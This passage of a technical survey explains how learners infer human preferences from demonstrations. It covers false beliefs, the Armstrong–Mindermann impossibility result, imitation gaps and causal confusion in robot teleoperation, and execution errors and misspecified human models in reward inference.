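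The method did worse when the person being watched had a false belief. On 300 questions about people searching for things in an apartment, it scored 67.5% overall with GPT-4, against 74.0% for humans. When the person's belief was false, it scored 46.6%, against 76.7% for humans. GPT-4 is now an old model and newer ones may do better, but false-belief cases are the ones in which ignoring the person's belief leads to the wrong goal.

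More recent systems do more to work out what the person could see. *UserHarness* (2026) has a language model reconstruct what a user observed and then infer what they believed and wanted. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot see a target construction from different sides. The robot's language model predicts what the person would do from their viewpoint under each possible goal, and compares these predictions with what the person does.

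A machine that has detected a false belief still has to decide whether to mention it. The robot in *MindHelper* (2026) keeps quiet until the belief gets in the way of the person's task, for example by fetching an apple from the refrigerator only after someone has failed to find it elsewhere. Under this rule, whether the robot steps in depends on how it defines the task. Someone who doesn't know about restaurant B can still reach restaurant A, but might have preferred lunch at B.

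### Why behaviour alone is not enough

All of these methods assume that people mostly pursue what they want, given what they believe. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner needs some assumption of this kind. They divide a person into a reward function and a *planner*, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including false beliefs, biases and poor planning. The learner sees only the resulting behaviour. Each row of this table gives one explanation for why someone always goes to restaurant A.

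| What the person wants | How the person chooses |
|---|---|
| A | Picks the best restaurant |
| B | Picks the best restaurant they know of, but doesn't know about B |
| B | Always picks the worst restaurant |
| Nothing in particular | Goes to A out of habit |

Behaviour alone can't rule out any reward, because for any reward and any behaviour, there is a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. More observation doesn't help, because this is true even if the learner knows what the person would do in every situation.

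Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour may not reveal what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a reward and a planner. A pair that reproduces the person's behaviour can't be much simpler than a description of that behaviour. "Wants nothing and always behaves like this" is barely longer than that description, which makes it one of the simplest explanations. A realistic account has to include much more, such as how strongly an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay for chocolate or wine, so Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is more complex. They do prove that reversing both the reward and the planner adds almost no length, so a person who wants something and pursues it is about as simple to describe as a person who wants the opposite and always fails.

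The choice between such explanations matters for a machine designed to help, because the explanations in the table imply that it should provide different lunches. The choice wouldn't matter for prediction alone, since theories that make identical predictions are interchangeable in practice, as the follow-up post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting running time as well as length still leaves the bad explanations among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails too, since in each bad explanation at least one of them is trivial. Requiring the two to be about equally complex would exclude the standard bad explanations, but there could be others whose complexity is split about evenly between the two.

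Another response is to watch people in more revealing situations. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob, who is betting confidently. Her hand beats anything except one unlikely pair of cards, and she calls. She may want the money and call because the odds favour her. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and call because his confidence suggests he holds that pair. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that, in practice, her behaviour when she knew Bob's cards would show which she wants. But they reply that anyone who interprets her behaviour this way is already relying on many assumptions about people, presumably including that she wants the same thing in both hands.

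They call these "normative assumptions" and argue that humans must share them, since people often agree about what others want and where they are being irrational. This is a reasonable answer to the impossibility result, and Evans and colleagues made assumptions of this kind. Their model allows walkers to be ignorant or weak-willed, but it excludes someone who consistently seeks out the worst meal.

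Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested a similar compromise on language models playing games about shared resources. The researchers told each model what to value so that they could compare their estimates with those instructions. Their method estimates preferences together with flaws such as short-sighted planning, repetition and random lapses. Estimates from one game helped predict choices in the others and broadly matched the priorities in the instructions. However, the researchers assumed how a player expects its partner to behave instead of inferring it, so a player's misjudgment of its partner could still show up as a preference.

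### Which wrong assumptions do harm

No simple model of human choice is exactly right, so we need to know how wrong a model can be before it leads us to infer the wrong preferences. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive the exact conditions under which a demonstrator can depart from each of three standard models without causing faulty inferences about the reward. The models are perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and maximal causal entropy, a related model of random choice.

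The restaurants illustrate both kinds of error. Suppose a person values B 1 unit more than A and follows the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. When they know both are open, they choose B 73% of the time. The learner estimates the difference in value from how often the person chooses each restaurant.

| Learner's mistake | Inferred value of B minus A |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| Assumes β = 2 | 0.5 |
| Assumes the person always knows B is open, when on 40% of days they don't | −0.25 |

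Getting β wrong halves every difference in value but leaves the order unchanged, so the learner still recommends B. The order reverses when the learner is wrong about what the person knows, because it sees them go to B on only 44% of days and concludes that they prefer A.

A walker who doesn't know about some of the restaurants is choosing from a shorter list than the learner assumes. Skalse and Abate cite work by Freedman and colleagues from 2020 on learners that are wrong about a person's options, and report that this error is catastrophic in some cases. They also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues from 2021, in which inaccurate models of human choice caused large errors in the inferred reward, and more accurate models reduced them.

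## Remote operators whose view differs from the robot's

Many robots learn from *teleoperation*, in which a person steers the robot while a computer records their commands and the robot's sensor readings. A policy trained on the recording has to choose actions from the sensor readings alone, but the operator may have acted on different information. Someone standing in the room can see objects outside the robot's camera image, and someone watching a screen can't feel what the robot's force sensors register. Evans and colleagues' program had to infer what a walker knew, whereas researchers who build a teleoperation system can control what the operator perceives, so they can vary it and measure the effect on the policy.

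### What cloning learns when the demonstrator knows more

*Behavioural cloning*, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the learner's observation. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved what this produces when the demonstrator has information that the learner lacks. For an observation o, the clone takes action a with probability

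π_clone(a | o) = Σ P(s | o) π_demo(a | s)

The sum is over the states s that look like o to the learner, and P(s | o) is the fraction of the training occurrences of o in which the state was s. The clone therefore averages the demonstrator's action probabilities over the states it can't tell apart. The imitation gap is the resulting difference between the clone's policy and the demonstrator's.

The averaging comes from the training loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gave to the demonstrator's action. Suppose the demonstrator goes left in half of the cases that look alike to the policy and right in the rest. A policy that goes left with probability p then has an average loss of −½ log p − ½ log(1 − p), which is smallest at p = ½. More demonstrations only bring the policy closer to ½.

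In one of Weihs and colleagues' examples, a goal lies at one end of a corridor and the learner starts in the middle. The demonstrator knows which end and walks straight there. A learner that imitates the demonstrator but sees only one square in each direction learns to step left or right at random until it is next to an end. If each end is 10 squares away, this learner needs 91 steps on average. A learner that walked to one end and turned back if the goal wasn't there would need 19. The demonstrations never include this strategy because the demonstrator already knows where the goal is.

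### Operators who see more than the robot

*Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* (Maniformer Real-World Manipulation Team, 2026) tested the effect on a real two-armed robot. The team placed a block outside the camera's initial view, and the robot had to pick it up with the nearer hand and put it in place. They collected demonstrations in three ways, used each set to fine-tune the existing robot control model π0.5, and ran 30 trials of each resulting policy.

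| How the operator worked | Correct arm | Pick-and-place success |
|---|---|---|
| Stood in the room, saw the block and reached for it | 50% | 33% |
| Had only the robot's view, but already knew where the block was | 53% | 40% |
| Had only the robot's view, and leaned the robot over to look before choosing an arm | 100% | 60% |

A random choice of arm is correct half the time, so the first two policies were guessing. The second protocol gave the operator and the robot the same view, but the operator already knew which side the block was on and reached before it came into sight. At the moment of choice, the camera image was therefore the same whether the block was on the left or the right, and the average in the formula still came to about one half. Matching the views helps only if the operator's decisions depend on the view.

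Under the third protocol, the block appeared in the image before either arm reached for it, so the two cases no longer looked alike. The demonstrations also included the leaning movement, and the policy learned it. A policy may need to keep some image history for this to work, since the block can leave the image again before the robot acts.

The result for arm choice is strong despite the small number of trials. The 95% confidence interval for the 47-point improvement runs from 27 to 64 points. The rise in pick-and-place success from 40% to 60% could more easily be chance. If choosing the wrong arm always led to failure, the robot succeeded in 75% of the trials with the correct arm under the second protocol and in 60% under the third, so there is no sign that searching improved the grasping itself. (The same paper reports that policies also copy detours and corrections for delayed video,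 but those are problems of execution.)

Restricting the operator's view can help even if it makes the demonstrations less efficient. In *Learning Coordinated Visuomotor Box-Pushing from Solo Demonstrations*, Matsumoto, Kinjo and colleagues (2026) trained teams of small wheeled robots to push 28 boxes into a hole in the middle of an arena 3.5 metres across. Each robot had only its own front camera and could not communicate with the others. One practised operator drove a single robot with a joystick, watching either the whole arena or only the live stream from the robot's camera. Each dataset contained 20,000 pairs of images and commands, or about an hour of driving.

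All the policies that Matsumoto and colleagues tested did substantially better when they learned from the camera-only demonstrations. An operator who sees the whole arena can steer towards a box or around a robot outside the camera image, and the clone has no way to learn when to do the same. Tripling the data from the operator with the full view was a less reliable remedy. It helped the best policy in teams of 20 robots but did little for a policy trained among moving robots. The experiment used one operator and averaged each score over three runs, so the size of the benefit could differ for other operators.

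*IGDrivSim* (Grislain, Vuorio and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result in a simulated maze. A clone with a short field of view did badly when the demonstrator could always see the goal. When the demonstrator had the same short view, the clone quickly reached the best return possible with that view, because the demonstrator had to search for the goal and so its demonstrations included searching.

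### A camera that the operator can move

An operator limited to the robot's view needs that view to be good enough for the task. In *Vision in Action*, Xiong, Xu and colleagues (2025) mounted a camera on the end of a third robot arm, which serves as a neck. The operator wears a virtual-reality headset and moves the camera by moving their head. If the operator looks into a bag or under a shelf, the recording contains both the movement and what it revealed.

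The robot's neck moves more slowly than a human head, and delayed video in a headset causes motion sickness. Xiong and colleagues therefore built a three-dimensional picture of the scene from the camera data and redrew it immediately for each head position, while the neck caught up. Six of eight test participants preferred this to ordinary video, although it made them slightly slower.

The researchers then trained policies to take an object out of a bag, move a cup between two shelves, and put a lime in a pot and the pot on a trivet. Policies that used the moving camera had a 45% higher average success rate than those that used a fixed chest camera and two wrist cameras. All the policies learned from the same demonstrations, so the difference came from the images each policy received.

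Adding views from the wrist cameras, which the operator had never looked through, to the moving camera's view lowered average success by about 18%. Xiong and colleagues suggest that objects often blocked the wrist views, and that a policy trained on few demonstrations could fit irrelevant details in them.

The newer *EgoReveal* (Kurihara, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) tries to teach camera movement without having the operator control a robot. People wear smart glasses while doing a task by hand. One policy learns to move a robot's camera until the target is clearly visible, and another then picks the target up. The method assumes that part of the target is in view from the start, so it would not handle the Maniformer team's block.

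### Causal confusion

The averaging formula doesn't explain why the wrist cameras did harm. If the robot receives everything the operator saw and more, there is no hidden information to average over, and an ideal clone would behave exactly like the operator. A real clone may instead base its actions on the wrong part of its input.

De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate this with a car. A clone learns to drive from images that show both the road and a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Because braking usually lasts for a while, the clone can predict most of it from the light, and it learns to brake when the light is on. When the clone is driving, it fails to brake for a pedestrian because the light stays off until it brakes. A second clone, trained with the dashboard covered, has to use the view of the road and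 drives well.

*Causal confusion* is the mistake of treating something that merely accompanies the demonstrator's actions as their cause. It does little harm while the demonstrator is driving, because the light and the braking still occur together, but that relationship changes once the clone chooses the actions.

This also makes the problem hard to notice in recorded data. De Haan and colleagues trained clones to play the video game Pong, with and without a symbol on the screen showing the previous action. The clones that saw the symbol predicted demonstrations they had not trained on better, but played worse. The paper also cites a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues. A clone given the car's recent positions predicted human driving better than a clone without them, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions on average.

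The same mistake can occur when an operator can't feel what the robot is touching. Suppose the robot records its grip force, but the operator sees only video. The force reading can't have caused the operator's actions, but it rises when the operator squeezes, and an operator who has started squeezing usually continues for a moment. A clone could therefore learn to squeeze when the force is already high. If a sturdy part and a fragile one look the same, the operator may also grip them equally hard, and then the demonstrations can't teach the robot to use its force sensor to protect the fragile part.

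De Haan and colleagues' fix begins by training one network with different combinations of its inputs switched off. With n inputs, the network can act as 2ⁿ different policies, each relying on a different set of possible causes. The learner then either runs some of these policies and compares their rewards, or asks an expert what to do in situations where they disagree. Asking the expert would work for the brake light, since a driver brakes for a pedestrian whether or not the light is on. Asking would be less useful for the grip, because an operator who couldn't feel the force during the demonstration still couldn't feel it when answering.

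*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) presents a method for the common case in which the misleading cue is the previous action. The method requires no further interaction with the expert or the environment. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) gives a single mathematical framework for factors hidden from the learner, whether or not the expert can observe them. A simpler precaution is to withhold from the robot any sensor data that the operator could not perceive, but the robot may need that data to do the job well.

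### Giving operators touch and depth

Alternatively, the interface can let the operator perceive what the sensor detects. In *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA* (2026), operators who had only stereo images in a headset struggled to judge how firmly the robot was holding an object. They let objects slip, gripped them too hard or used too much force when inserting parts. In a gear-assembly task, they succeeded in 85 of 100 attempts and took 75 minutes. With a visual display of force and touch, they succeeded in 93 attempts and took 65 minutes.

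*PACE* (2026) found that plugging in connectors was much harder without force feedback, even with the same operator, device and task set-up. Without it, success rates were below 30% for a key, a three-pin plug, a USB plug and an Ethernet plug, which left too few good demonstrations to train on. Only a two-pin plug allowed a full comparison. With force feedback, operators pressed that plug more steadily and handled it more consistently across attempts.

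Touch can also make up for poor depth perception. In a simulated stacking task in *ACE-F* (2025), operators judged distance by feeling contact. Policies trained on demonstrations with force feedback did better in every task tested. In *The Missing Touch* (2026), operators could feel the shape of the contact as well as its presence. A policy trained on their demonstrations completed its task 29% faster than one trained on demonstrations without tactile feedback, and deviated 31% less from human behaviour.

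These results don't show that causal confusion occurred, because operators who can feel what they are doing give better demonstrations, which would benefit any policy. *HapticWorld* (2026) comes closer to isolating the mismatch by comparing two identical policies that both received torque readings, each trained on 50 demonstrations. One policy learned from operators who could feel the torque, and the other from operators who could not. The policy that learned from operators with feedback did substantially better, so recording the torque did not make up for the operators' inability to feel it.

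However, the demonstrations took place inside a learned simulator. Operators without feedback applied forces outside the range the simulator had learned from, in both directions, so some of the harm may have come from inaccurate simulation.

### What the operator sees and what the policy receives

Yamaguchi, Kamiguchi and colleagues (2026), in *What Novice Operators See Changes What the Policy Learns*, varied both the operator's view and the robot's. Their system, PointHand, can replace the image of a robot hand with 11 dots at its fingertips and joints, so the hand doesn't block the view. Eighteen novices each used it in 100 attempts to put a simulated mug in a box. Six saw the real shape of the hand, six saw all the dots highlighted, and six saw the dots with only the thumb and index finger highlighted. Four experts who saw the real shape provided a reference.

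The researchers then trained two kinds of policy on samples of 100 successful demonstrations from each group. One kind received the robot's joint positions and a dense cloud of points from a depth camera, which always showed the real hand. The other received only the positions of the 11 hand dots and two points on the mug. The last two columns give the percentage of trials in which each policy finished within 400 steps.

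| Hand shown to the operator | Successful demonstrations | Point-cloud policy | Dot policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real shape | 320 of 600 | 48% | 56% |
| All dots highlighted | 352 of 600 | 54% | 54% |
| Thumb and index finger highlighted | 441 of 600 | 46% | 57% |
| Real shape (experts) | 360 of 400 | 62% | 70% |

Highlighting the thumb and index finger produced the most successful demonstrations. Among the novices' demonstrations, those made with this highlighting were the worst for training the point-cloud policy but the best for training the dot policy. To explain this, Yamaguchi and colleagues argue that demonstrations can be consistent given the cues the operator uses but inconsistent given the inputs of a policy that doesn't receive those cues.

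Showing the operator the dots did not always help, since the demonstrations with all dots highlighted worked no better for the dot policy than for the point-cloud policy. The three novice groups differed by less than 4 points under the dot policy, and each group had only six people. The clearest evidence of a benefit is that the thumb-and-index demonstrations worked better with the dot policy than with the point-cloud policy in all five training repetitions. The two policies used different network designs, so the dots may not account for all of that improvement.

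### Learning what the demonstrations leave out

Sometimes no one can give the demonstrator and the learner the same information. The demonstrator may be a program with a complete map, or the data may already exist. The learner then needs guidance besides the demonstrations.

Weihs and colleagues' method, ADVISOR, uses rewards where imitation can't work. They illustrate the problem with a set of doors. If there are four, the first has a combination lock and a reward of 1 behind it. The other three are unlocked, and one hides a reward of 2 while the other two each hide a penalty of 2. The demonstrator knows where the reward of 2 is and always opens that door. Without that knowledge, a clone opens one of the three unlocked doors at random and gets −0.67 on average, when its best policy would be to open the locked door.

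ADVISOR trains an extra policy by imitation alone to find out which of the demonstrator's actions the learner can reproduce. It then weights the two kinds of training in each state:

w = exp(−αd)

loss = w × imitation loss + (1 − w) × reinforcement learning loss

Here d measures how far the demonstrator's action probabilities are from the extra policy's, and α controls how quickly the weight w falls as d grows. At the doors, the demonstrator always chooses the right one and the extra policy gives it a probability of one third, so d is log 3 and w is 3^−α. With α = 4, the weight on imitation is about 1%.

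In Weihs and colleagues' tests of this task, methods based on ADVISOR earned a reward of 1, reinforcement learning earned 0 and imitation earned −0.59. The advantage was smaller in realistic simulated buildings. When the task was to reach a given position, ADVISOR succeeded 88% of the time, against 77% for imitation and 79% for reinforcement learning. When the task was to find a kind of object, ADVISOR learned faster than reinforcement learning, but its final success rate was slightly lower, at 30% against 32%.

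ADVISOR's rule would not help when the demonstrator perceives less than the learner. If a householder wipes every damp patch, the robot can easily predict this from its own observations, so d would be close to zero and the robot would imitate the householder almost completely, even when a leak caused the patch.

A full reward function is often unavailable, so Grislain and colleagues' driving benchmark, IGDrivSim, tests whether simple penalties are enough. Its demonstrations are recordings of human drivers, who can hear horns that a car's sensors may miss but have blind spots that the sensors may cover. The benchmark widens this mismatch by limiting the simulated car's view or adding noise. The researchers compared cloning alone with cloning plus reinforcement learning, where the only rewards were penalties for collisions and leaving the road.

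The penalties made driving slightly safer overall. A car that could see only 4 metres around itself left the road in 4.3% of scenarios, down from 7.2%, but still collided in about 24%. Some of the improvement may be unrelated to the imitation gap, because penalties also reduced collisions for the car with an unrestricted view, from 22.2% of scenarios to 21.2%. However, Grislain and colleagues note that even this car did not perceive exactly what the human driver had.

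In *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap*, Vuorio, Fellows and colleagues (2024) do not rely on observed rewards. Their example is a robot that learns to pick fruit from demonstrations by people who can feel whether it is ripe. The robot has no sense of touch, so it would learn to pick any fruit that looks ripe from one side. It would do better to turn doubtful fruit around and look at the back, but people never demonstrate this because they can feel the fruit.

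The method uses inverse reinforcement learning to estimate what the demonstrator wants, while allowing for what the demonstrator knew. The designer then supplies an assumption about how hard it is to gather information. Finally, the method finds the best policy for a learner that is uncertain about its situation.

Vuorio and colleagues apply this to the tiger problem, using the rewards from Choi and Kim's test (10, −100 and −1) but a demonstrator who knows where the tiger is. If listening always reveals the right door and rewards are not discounted, a clone that guesses gets −45 on average and a learner that listens first gets 9. The result depends on the value the designer assumes listening has. If that value is too low, the learner guesses too soon, and if it equals the value of finding the treasure, the learner listens forever. The method also needs a simulator and a list of the situations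 where exploring is possible.

### When the same data mislead a learner about goals

Most of these experiments measured whether a policy worked, but a policy can fail even when the demonstrations are good evidence of what the operator wanted. In the out-of-view block task, a learner that was given where each block had been, and assumed the operator knew this too, could correctly infer a preference for the nearer hand, while a clone trained on the same recordings would still lack the information needed to choose the right hand.

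If the learner wrongly assumed that the operator knew only what the camera showed, the operator would seem to choose an arm without bothering to look. The tiger problem shows how large this kind of error can be. An uninformed person who opens a door at random gets −45 on average, while one who listens first gets 10 minus the penalty for listening. A learner that thinks the demonstrator is uninformed can explain the lack of listening only by inferring that the penalty is more than 55, or that the tiger is much less bad than it really is. The demonstrator's success should make the learner doubt its assumption, because someone guessing would choose correctly ten times in a row only about once in 1,000 attempts.

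Vuorio and colleagues tested a case in which a learner infers the wrong goal. A simulated expert repeatedly travelled to a reward by one of two routes, one of which carried a penalty. The better route was closed 90% of the time, and the expert knew when, so it usually took the worse one. A learner that ignored the expert's extra knowledge inferred a reward that favoured the worse route even when the better one was open. A policy trained on this inferred reward did worse than one trained on the true reward. When the learner also inferred whether the better route had been open, the resulting policy did as well as one trained on the true reward.

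The touch experiments did not infer rewards, but a reward learner could make the same mistake with their data as with the householder's wiping. If it assumed the operator could feel the force, it would conclude that an operator who crushed a part did not mind crushing it. The PointHand and box-pushing experiments tested only cloned policies, so they provide no direct evidence about inferred goals.

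Causal confusion can also affect learned rewards. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments by Tien and colleagues in which a learner inferred rewards from people's preferences between pairs of robot behaviours. In all three robot tasks, the learner rewarded features that merely accompanied what people preferred, even when it had many comparisons to learn from.

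## Demonstrators who see correctly and act wrongly

An *execution error* occurs when a demonstrator sees everything that matters and knows which action is right, but does something else. For example, an operator may recognize that a part is fragile but still crush it because the gripper closes later or harder than they intended. Another operator may crush the same part because they mistake it for a sturdy one. The two recordings can look identical, but a better camera would help only the operator who misidentified the part, while the other would need better controls.

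### Slips that average out and errors that do not

In an invented example, an operator steers a robot that sets glasses down on a table, and wants them 10 cm from the edge. A learner records where the glasses end up and estimates the distance m that the operator prefers. It assumes Boltzmann rationality and values a glass at distance x as −(x − m)², so

P(x) ∝ exp(−β(x − m)²)

This is a bell curve centred on m, and the most likely value of m is the average recorded distance.

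Suppose the operator's hand is unsteady, so the distances vary with a standard deviation of 2 cm (β = 1/8). After 100 glasses, the average will usually be within about 0.2 cm of the true preference. As with the restaurants, assuming the wrong β changes only how strong the preference seems. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that misjudging how random a demonstrator is has the same effect as rescaling the demonstrator's whole reward.

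Now suppose that the robot also stops late and carries every glass 4 cm too far towards the edge.

| Preferred distance | What happens | Average distance | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cm | Random slips | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 10 cm | Random slips, and the robot stops 4 cm late | 6 cm | 6 cm |
| 6 cm | Random slips | 6 cm | 6 cm |

More demonstrations make the learner more confident in the wrong estimate. After 100 glasses, the true preference is 20 standard errors from the estimate. A robot with precise control that acts on this estimate would put every glass 6 cm from the edge.

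The last two rows produce the same recordings, an instance of Armstrong and Mindermann's point that behaviour alone can't separate preferences from errors. Changing the conditions can help distinguish them. If the operator brings the glasses in from the other side, stopping late leaves them 14 cm from the edge, whereas someone who wanted 6 cm would still aim for 6. This test assumes the operator wants the same distance from either side. The offset may also not be an error. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a learner's list of relevant features inevitably misses things the expert cared about, such as a child who can't reach far across the table.

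The Boltzmann formula is still standard, although it has no term for systematic errors. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies it to demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops, with β as the only parameter for human error.

Errors can average to zero across a dataset and still do harm. The Maniformer team tested this in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, using faulty joint readings instead of faulty operators. They added constant offsets to the joint angles in batches of demonstrations and chose the offsets to cancel out over the whole dataset. The resulting policy passed a test tube from one robot arm to the other and inserted it in a rack in 20% of trials, compared with 63% for a policy trained on clean data. A third policy, trained on 25 clean demonstrations and 75 whose offsets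 did not cancel, succeeded in 67%. Because each offset was constant within a demonstration, opposite offsets in other demonstrations did not correct it, but the 25 clean demonstrations apparently did.

### Late video and awkward controls

Delay is a common source of consistent error in teleoperation. The Maniformer paper describes a robot that responds quickly while its video reaches the operator late. The operator notices an overshoot only after it has happened, waits for the video to catch up, and then steers back. If the robot's hand moves at 10 cm per second and the video is 200 milliseconds old, the hand is 2 cm beyond where it appears to be.

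The team measured the cost of delay in simulation by asking operators to move a robot's hand to a target as quickly as possible. With a 2 cm target, this took about 13 seconds with no added delay, 26 seconds with 200 milliseconds added and 62 seconds with 800. Once the total delay fell below about 100 milliseconds, reducing it further made little difference. *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality* breaks the total into four parts:

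total delay = sending the command + processing it + moving the slowest body part needed + returning the video

Some filters that smooth the operator's commands take less than 0.01 milliseconds to run but delay the robot's movement by more than 200 milliseconds, so the team recommends timing the robot's response rather than the software.

Delayed video causes errors of both perception and execution. An image of the hand at the target looks the same whether the hand has stopped there or has since moved on, so the two states are aliased until newer images arrive. An operator who knows about the delay can move in small steps and wait after each one, but then the waiting becomes part of the demonstration. The recording may also pair each command with the image the camera captured at that moment, although the operator was reacting to an older one. A policy trained on those pairs would learn to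 keep pushing forward after the hand has reached the target.

Awkward controls also distort demonstrations. When operators used hand controllers for every part of the robot, they took a median of 35.7 seconds to pick an item off the floor and put it on a table behind the robot. When a headset steered the base and head and software moved the waist, they took 16.7 seconds. With stiff controls, the robot keeps pushing towards the commanded position even when a door's hinge prevents that motion, so the operator has to keep adjusting. An experienced operator opened a door in 83% of 30 attempts with stiff controls, and in every attempt with controls that yielded to contact. The peak force in a representative attempt was 121 newtons with the stiff controls and 35 with the yielding ones.

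### What a policy copies

The Maniformer team then tested whether a policy copies these pauses and corrections. The robot had to move a block with its right arm and then do the same with its left. The team trained four policies on 100 demonstrations each, of which 0%, 20%, 50% or 80% contained pauses and detours. The demonstrations with pauses and detours had wrist paths 33% longer than the clean ones and about 1.8 times the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes.

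| Demonstrations with pauses and detours | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist path in demonstrations (m) | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.04 |
| Wrist path of policy (m) | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.06 | 1.13 |
| Jerk in demonstrations (rad/s³) | 3.29 | 3.82 | 4.73 | 5.46 |
| Jerk of policy (rad/s³) | 3.23 | 3.28 | 3.98 | 4.21 |
| Policy's time to final release (s) | 25.3 | 28.6 | 29.5 | 32.6 |

From the first column to the last, the policy's path length grew about 90% as much as the demonstrations' did, but its jerk grew only about 45% as much. The policy therefore kept nearly all of the detour while smoothing out much of the roughness. It also took 29% longer to finish. The wrist moved at about the same speed throughout, so the extra time came from longer paths and more waiting.

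Almost half of this slowdown had already appeared at 20%, when the policy's jerk had hardly changed. The policy plans its movements in short chunks, and at 20% the speeds where chunks meet already matched much less well. The team suspect that pauses and corrections pair the same situation with conflicting actions, so successive chunks are inconsistent. They have not tested this explanation, and the experiment covered only one task and one kind of policy.

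The team advise fixing the controls first, and judging demonstrations by path length, smoothness and duration as well as success. However, a filter on path length alone would wrongly reject the demonstrations in which operators leaned the robot over to find the out-of-view block. A reward learner could make the opposite mistake by treating every detour as deliberate and inferring that the operator had some reason to avoid the direct route.

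### Inferring how a person thinks the controls work

Some consistent errors come from a wrong idea of how the machine responds. The person sees the situation correctly and knows where they want to go, but expects a command to have an effect it doesn't have. This is partly an error of belief, although it shows up as bad control. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) starts from the idea that a poor action in the real world may be nearly the best one in the world as the person imagines it.

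They assume that the person chooses action a in state s with a probability proportional to exp(Q(s, a)), where

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

V(s′) is the value of continuing from s′, and T gives the probabilities the person assigns to what happens next. Standard inverse reinforcement learning sets T to the machine's real behaviour and infers the reward R. Reddy and colleagues first give people tasks with known goals, so that R is known, and find the T that makes the recorded actions most likely. They can then hold T fixed and infer R in new tasks.

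One known task isn't enough to infer what someone believes their commands do, because a person who always heads for the same target may believe that every command leads there. Using many targets rules out this explanation. Reddy and colleagues also try limiting T to outcomes that some real command could produce.

In a test of the method, a simulated user believed that arrow keys set an object's speed, when they actually set its acceleration. Because this user ignored inertia, the object swung back and forth around the target or left the screen. The method correctly inferred that the user believed the keys controlled speed and inertia did not exist.

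Another simulated user had mixed up the direction keys on a grid. Standard inverse reinforcement learning inferred the wrong rewards from this user's moves, but inferred accurate ones when it used the recovered T. Estimating T and R together, without known goals, did better than chance but much worse than estimating them in two steps.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires engines to land a spacecraft between two flags. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity, and the T that best explained their play was that of a slower version of the game. Reddy and colleagues used this T to build an assistant. For each command, it calculated where the player expected the craft to go next, then chose the command that would take it there in the actual game. This didn't require information about where the player wanted to land.

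Players landed successfully with the assistant significantly more often than without it, and they crashed less. Their average agreement with the statement "My intended actions were carried out" was 5.25 on a seven-point scale with the assistant and 2.75 without it. Every player played under both conditions, and the researchers varied the order so that practice would not explain the difference.

The result doesn't prove that players were wrong about the physics. Someone who understood the game perfectly but reacted slowly might also play as if it ran at a slower speed. Reddy and colleagues raise a similar possibility, that people know the real dynamics but plan with a simpler version because the full calculation is too hard. The assistant can help in each case, but explaining gravity would help only a player who had misunderstood it. The study with human players tested only assistance, and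 Reddy and colleagues tested the inference of people's goals only on simulated users.

### How accurate a model of human error needs to be

*Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) simulated people with known rewards and biases to measure how much it matters when a learner has the wrong model of a person's mistakes. Some were shortsighted, some were too optimistic, and some overestimated their control over random events. When the learner treated them all as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were sometimes worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. The learner often did much better when it knew the type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

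A known bias can make behaviour more informative than perfectly rational behaviour. In one of their tests, a simulated driver had one of four possible rewards. A driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever the reward was, so the learner gained only 0.004 units of information out of a possible 1.386 (the natural logarithm of 4). A driver who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if the reward gave enough weight to speed, and merged otherwise. The learner gained 0.696 units from watching this driver, about as much as narrowing four possibilities to two.

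Chan and colleagues tested several biases on small random problems and found that all but one were more informative than perfect rationality at some strength. They suggest training people to act shortsightedly when they demonstrate, although the learner would need a precise model of the bias to benefit. Some known errors lack this advantage. For example, a learner that knows the robot stops 4 cm late can correct for the delay, but it learns nothing new from the delay about what the operator wants.

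In the first theorem of *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) show that a nearly correct model of a person can still lead a learner to infer a very wrong reward. For any recording of continuous actions, they construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model assumes but whose reward is very different from the one the learner infers. This person's action probabilities differ from the model's only at the exact actions in the recording, so real people are unlikely to behave this way.

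Their second theorem is more encouraging:

average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × D

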